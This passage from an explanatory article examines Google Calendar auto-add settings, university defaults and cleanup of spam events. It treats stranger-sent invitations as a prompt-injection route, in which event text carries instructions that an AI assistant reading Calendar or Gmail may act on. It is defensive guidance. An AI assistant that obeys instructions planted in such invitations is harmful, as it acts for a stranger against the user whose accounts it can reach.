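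If Nassi and colleagues are right that most people keep the default, a stranger can still place an event on most Google calendars. The August changes made it easier for organisations to fix this, but they still have to choose to do so.

### What changed at Brown University

Brown University's IT office replaced "From everyone" with the known-sender option as the default for the whole university. Its page *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* attributes the change to a global increase in "calendar phishing". Scammers and uninvited vendors were placing events on people's calendars, often without an accompanying email or in ways that got past the university's filters. The page does not mention AI assistants, but the change also helps against prompt injection because a stranger's malicious instructions arrive by the same route.

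Most internal scheduling stayed the same, because anyone with a Brown address counts as known. Invitations from unknown outsiders now stay in the recipient's email until the recipient approves them. Brown let people return to the old setting if the new one disrupted their work, but warned that this would let scammers back onto their calendars. Since August 2026, universities like Brown have been able to remove that option.

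The change mostly inconveniences honest people who are contacting someone for the first time. Suppose a historian in Lisbon invites a Brown professor she has never contacted to a call at three on Thursday. Under the old default, the event would have immediately blocked that hour on the professor's calendar. Now the invitation arrives only as an email, because Calendar has no more evidence about the historian than about the gardening club. A colleague looking for a free slot may book the same hour before the professor finds the email in her full inbox. Exame gives similar examples, including job interviews and first meetings with suppliers or clients.

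Brown University's *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* suggests two ways to reduce the problem. People who work with many outsiders can create a Gmail filter that finds calendar files from addresses outside the university, stars the emails and puts them under a label such as "EXTERNAL INVITES". Brown also tells people whose calendars somebody else manages to share withheld invitations with that person, who might otherwise never see them.

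#### Accepting one invitation or trusting the sender

Mount Holyoke College, in Massachusetts, adopted the same default on December 1, 2025. The college's *Manage Google Calendar to block spam* explains that the email for a withheld invitation asks the recipient whether to add "this and future invitations" from the sender automatically. A recipient who agrees makes the sender known. According to the college, answering only "Yes" or "Maybe" adds that one event and leaves the sender unknown.

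If that is right, an attacker gains less by sending a harmless invitation first, because Maya can accept it without the next one appearing on her calendar automatically. But the same page later includes anyone whose invitations the user has accepted before in its definition of a known sender. Google says that future invitations appear automatically once the user marks a sender as known or interacts with them, but doesn't specify whether replying "Yes" is enough.

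Exame recommends a test in which the user sends invitations from a second Google account that is not in their contacts and has never exchanged emails with the first. Accepting one with a plain "Yes" and then sending another would show whether the second account had become known to the first. Afterwards, the user removes the second account from "Other contacts" so that Calendar treats it as unknown again.

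### The controls against four attackers

The table shows how each control would affect invitations to Maya from four kinds of attacker. "Respond first" is the option that waits for her to answer the email.

| Control | Stranger | Past correspondent | Colleague | Contact with a hijacked account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known senders only | Event stays off until Maya accepts | Event appears if Google counts the earlier contact | Event appears | Event appears |
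| Respond first | Event stays off until Maya responds | Event stays off until Maya responds | Event stays off until Maya responds | Event stays off until Maya responds |
| Blocking | Stops this account, but the attacker can open another | Stops this account, but the attacker may use another | Stops new invitations but not existing calendar access | Stops the attacker and the real friend |
| Administrator limits | Keep the event off if "From everyone" is unavailable | Keep the event off reliably only if "respond first" is compulsory | Keep the event off only if "respond first" is compulsory | Keep the event off only if "respond first" is compulsory |

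Unlike the other controls, blocking requires Maya to notice the attacker first, and by then her assistant may already have read the event. Blocking also works poorly against bulk senders. In the phishing campaigns that Check Point counted, attackers used almost as many addresses as emails, so a blocked address would rarely have been used again.

A colleague is easier to stop this way, since an employee can't just open another account at the company. But Maya would need to be fairly sure before she blocked someone she works with, because the block also covers services such as Chat and Drive. A friend whose account has been hijacked is a simpler case, because she can block the account, tell the friend by phone and unblock it later, although the friend will have to resend any removed invitations.

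Accounts differ on which past correspondents count as known. Techlicious takes "interacted with" to include anyone the user has emailed. Mount Holyoke's wording is broader and gives emails sent "to or from" a person as an example. If receiving an email were enough, a stranger who knew this could get past the known-sender option by sending an email before the invitation. The narrower reading is more plausible, because the broader one would let almost every spammer through, but an organisation that relies on the option would be wise to test it.

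Administrator limits only stop users from choosing a weaker option than the organisation wants. To block invitations from a colleague's hijacked account as well as from strangers, an administrator would have to make everyone respond by email before any meeting appeared on their calendar, including meetings with their own team. Few companies are likely to accept that for all staff, though it might suit a small group with access to sensitive information.

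### Withheld invitations still arrive by email

An invitation that Calendar holds back still reaches Maya's mailbox, where an assistant with access to her email can read the gardening club's text.

Holding the event back is still an improvement. An event that might have appeared silently now produces a message that Maya can see and a spam filter can inspect. The filter may catch a fake billing notice, but a polite request to summarise some meetings contains fewer signs of spam. The attacker also loses control over when the assistant is likely to read the text.

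Even if Maya doesn't mention her email, a broad request for help with the day could bring in the withheld text, because Ask Gemini in Chat can search both Gmail and Calendar.

Brown's email filter, which collects outside invitations under one label for a person to review, creates a similar difficulty if that person asks an assistant to sort them and accept anything important. The assistant then has to read a series of descriptions written by strangers, with permission to act on what it finds. Nobody has published such an attack against Brown's filter, and the risk depends on the assistant's own safeguards. People can avoid this risk by reviewing the labeled invitations without the assistant.

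If the assistant offers calendar and mailbox access separately, someone who wants help only with scheduling can connect just the calendar. If they also choose a stricter auto-add option, a stranger's invitation has no obvious way to reach the model before they accept it. The user loses a good deal, though, because the assistant can no longer find the emails that explain what a meeting is about.

Some events bypass the auto-add setting. Android apps with permission to change the calendar can create such events, and Google recommends checking those permissions if spam continues after the user has limited the setting to known senders. Calendar also creates entries from booking confirmations in Gmail, such as those for flights and hotels. Techlicious notes that the invitation setting does not affect this feature.

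### Old events stay on the calendar

Switching to a stricter setting doesn't remove events already on the calendar, which matters most for events that repeat. For example, if a gardening club sent Maya a weekly event called "Watering the ferns" in July and her employer removed the "From everyone" option in August, the event would still appear every Thursday in December.

A reply in *Security Flaw*, a thread on Google's developer forum, confirms that moving the original email to the spam folder does not remove the event. One participant had received spam events for a month, and then Google warned them that an event on their calendar might violate its policies.

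Reporting an unwanted event as spam is usually the best way to remove it. ConsumerAffairs notes that this deletes the whole series if the event repeats. According to Infobae, the option works only for events sent from Google Calendar, so users have to delete others by hand. An organisation that tightens its settings should therefore also ask staff to check the coming months for events they don't recognise.

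Deleted events can also come back when devices synchronise their calendars. Malwarebytes advises deleting the event everywhere it exists, including in Outlook and the phone's calendar app, according to Infobae. Otherwise, an assistant connected to one of those calendars could keep reading a copy that Maya thought she had removed.
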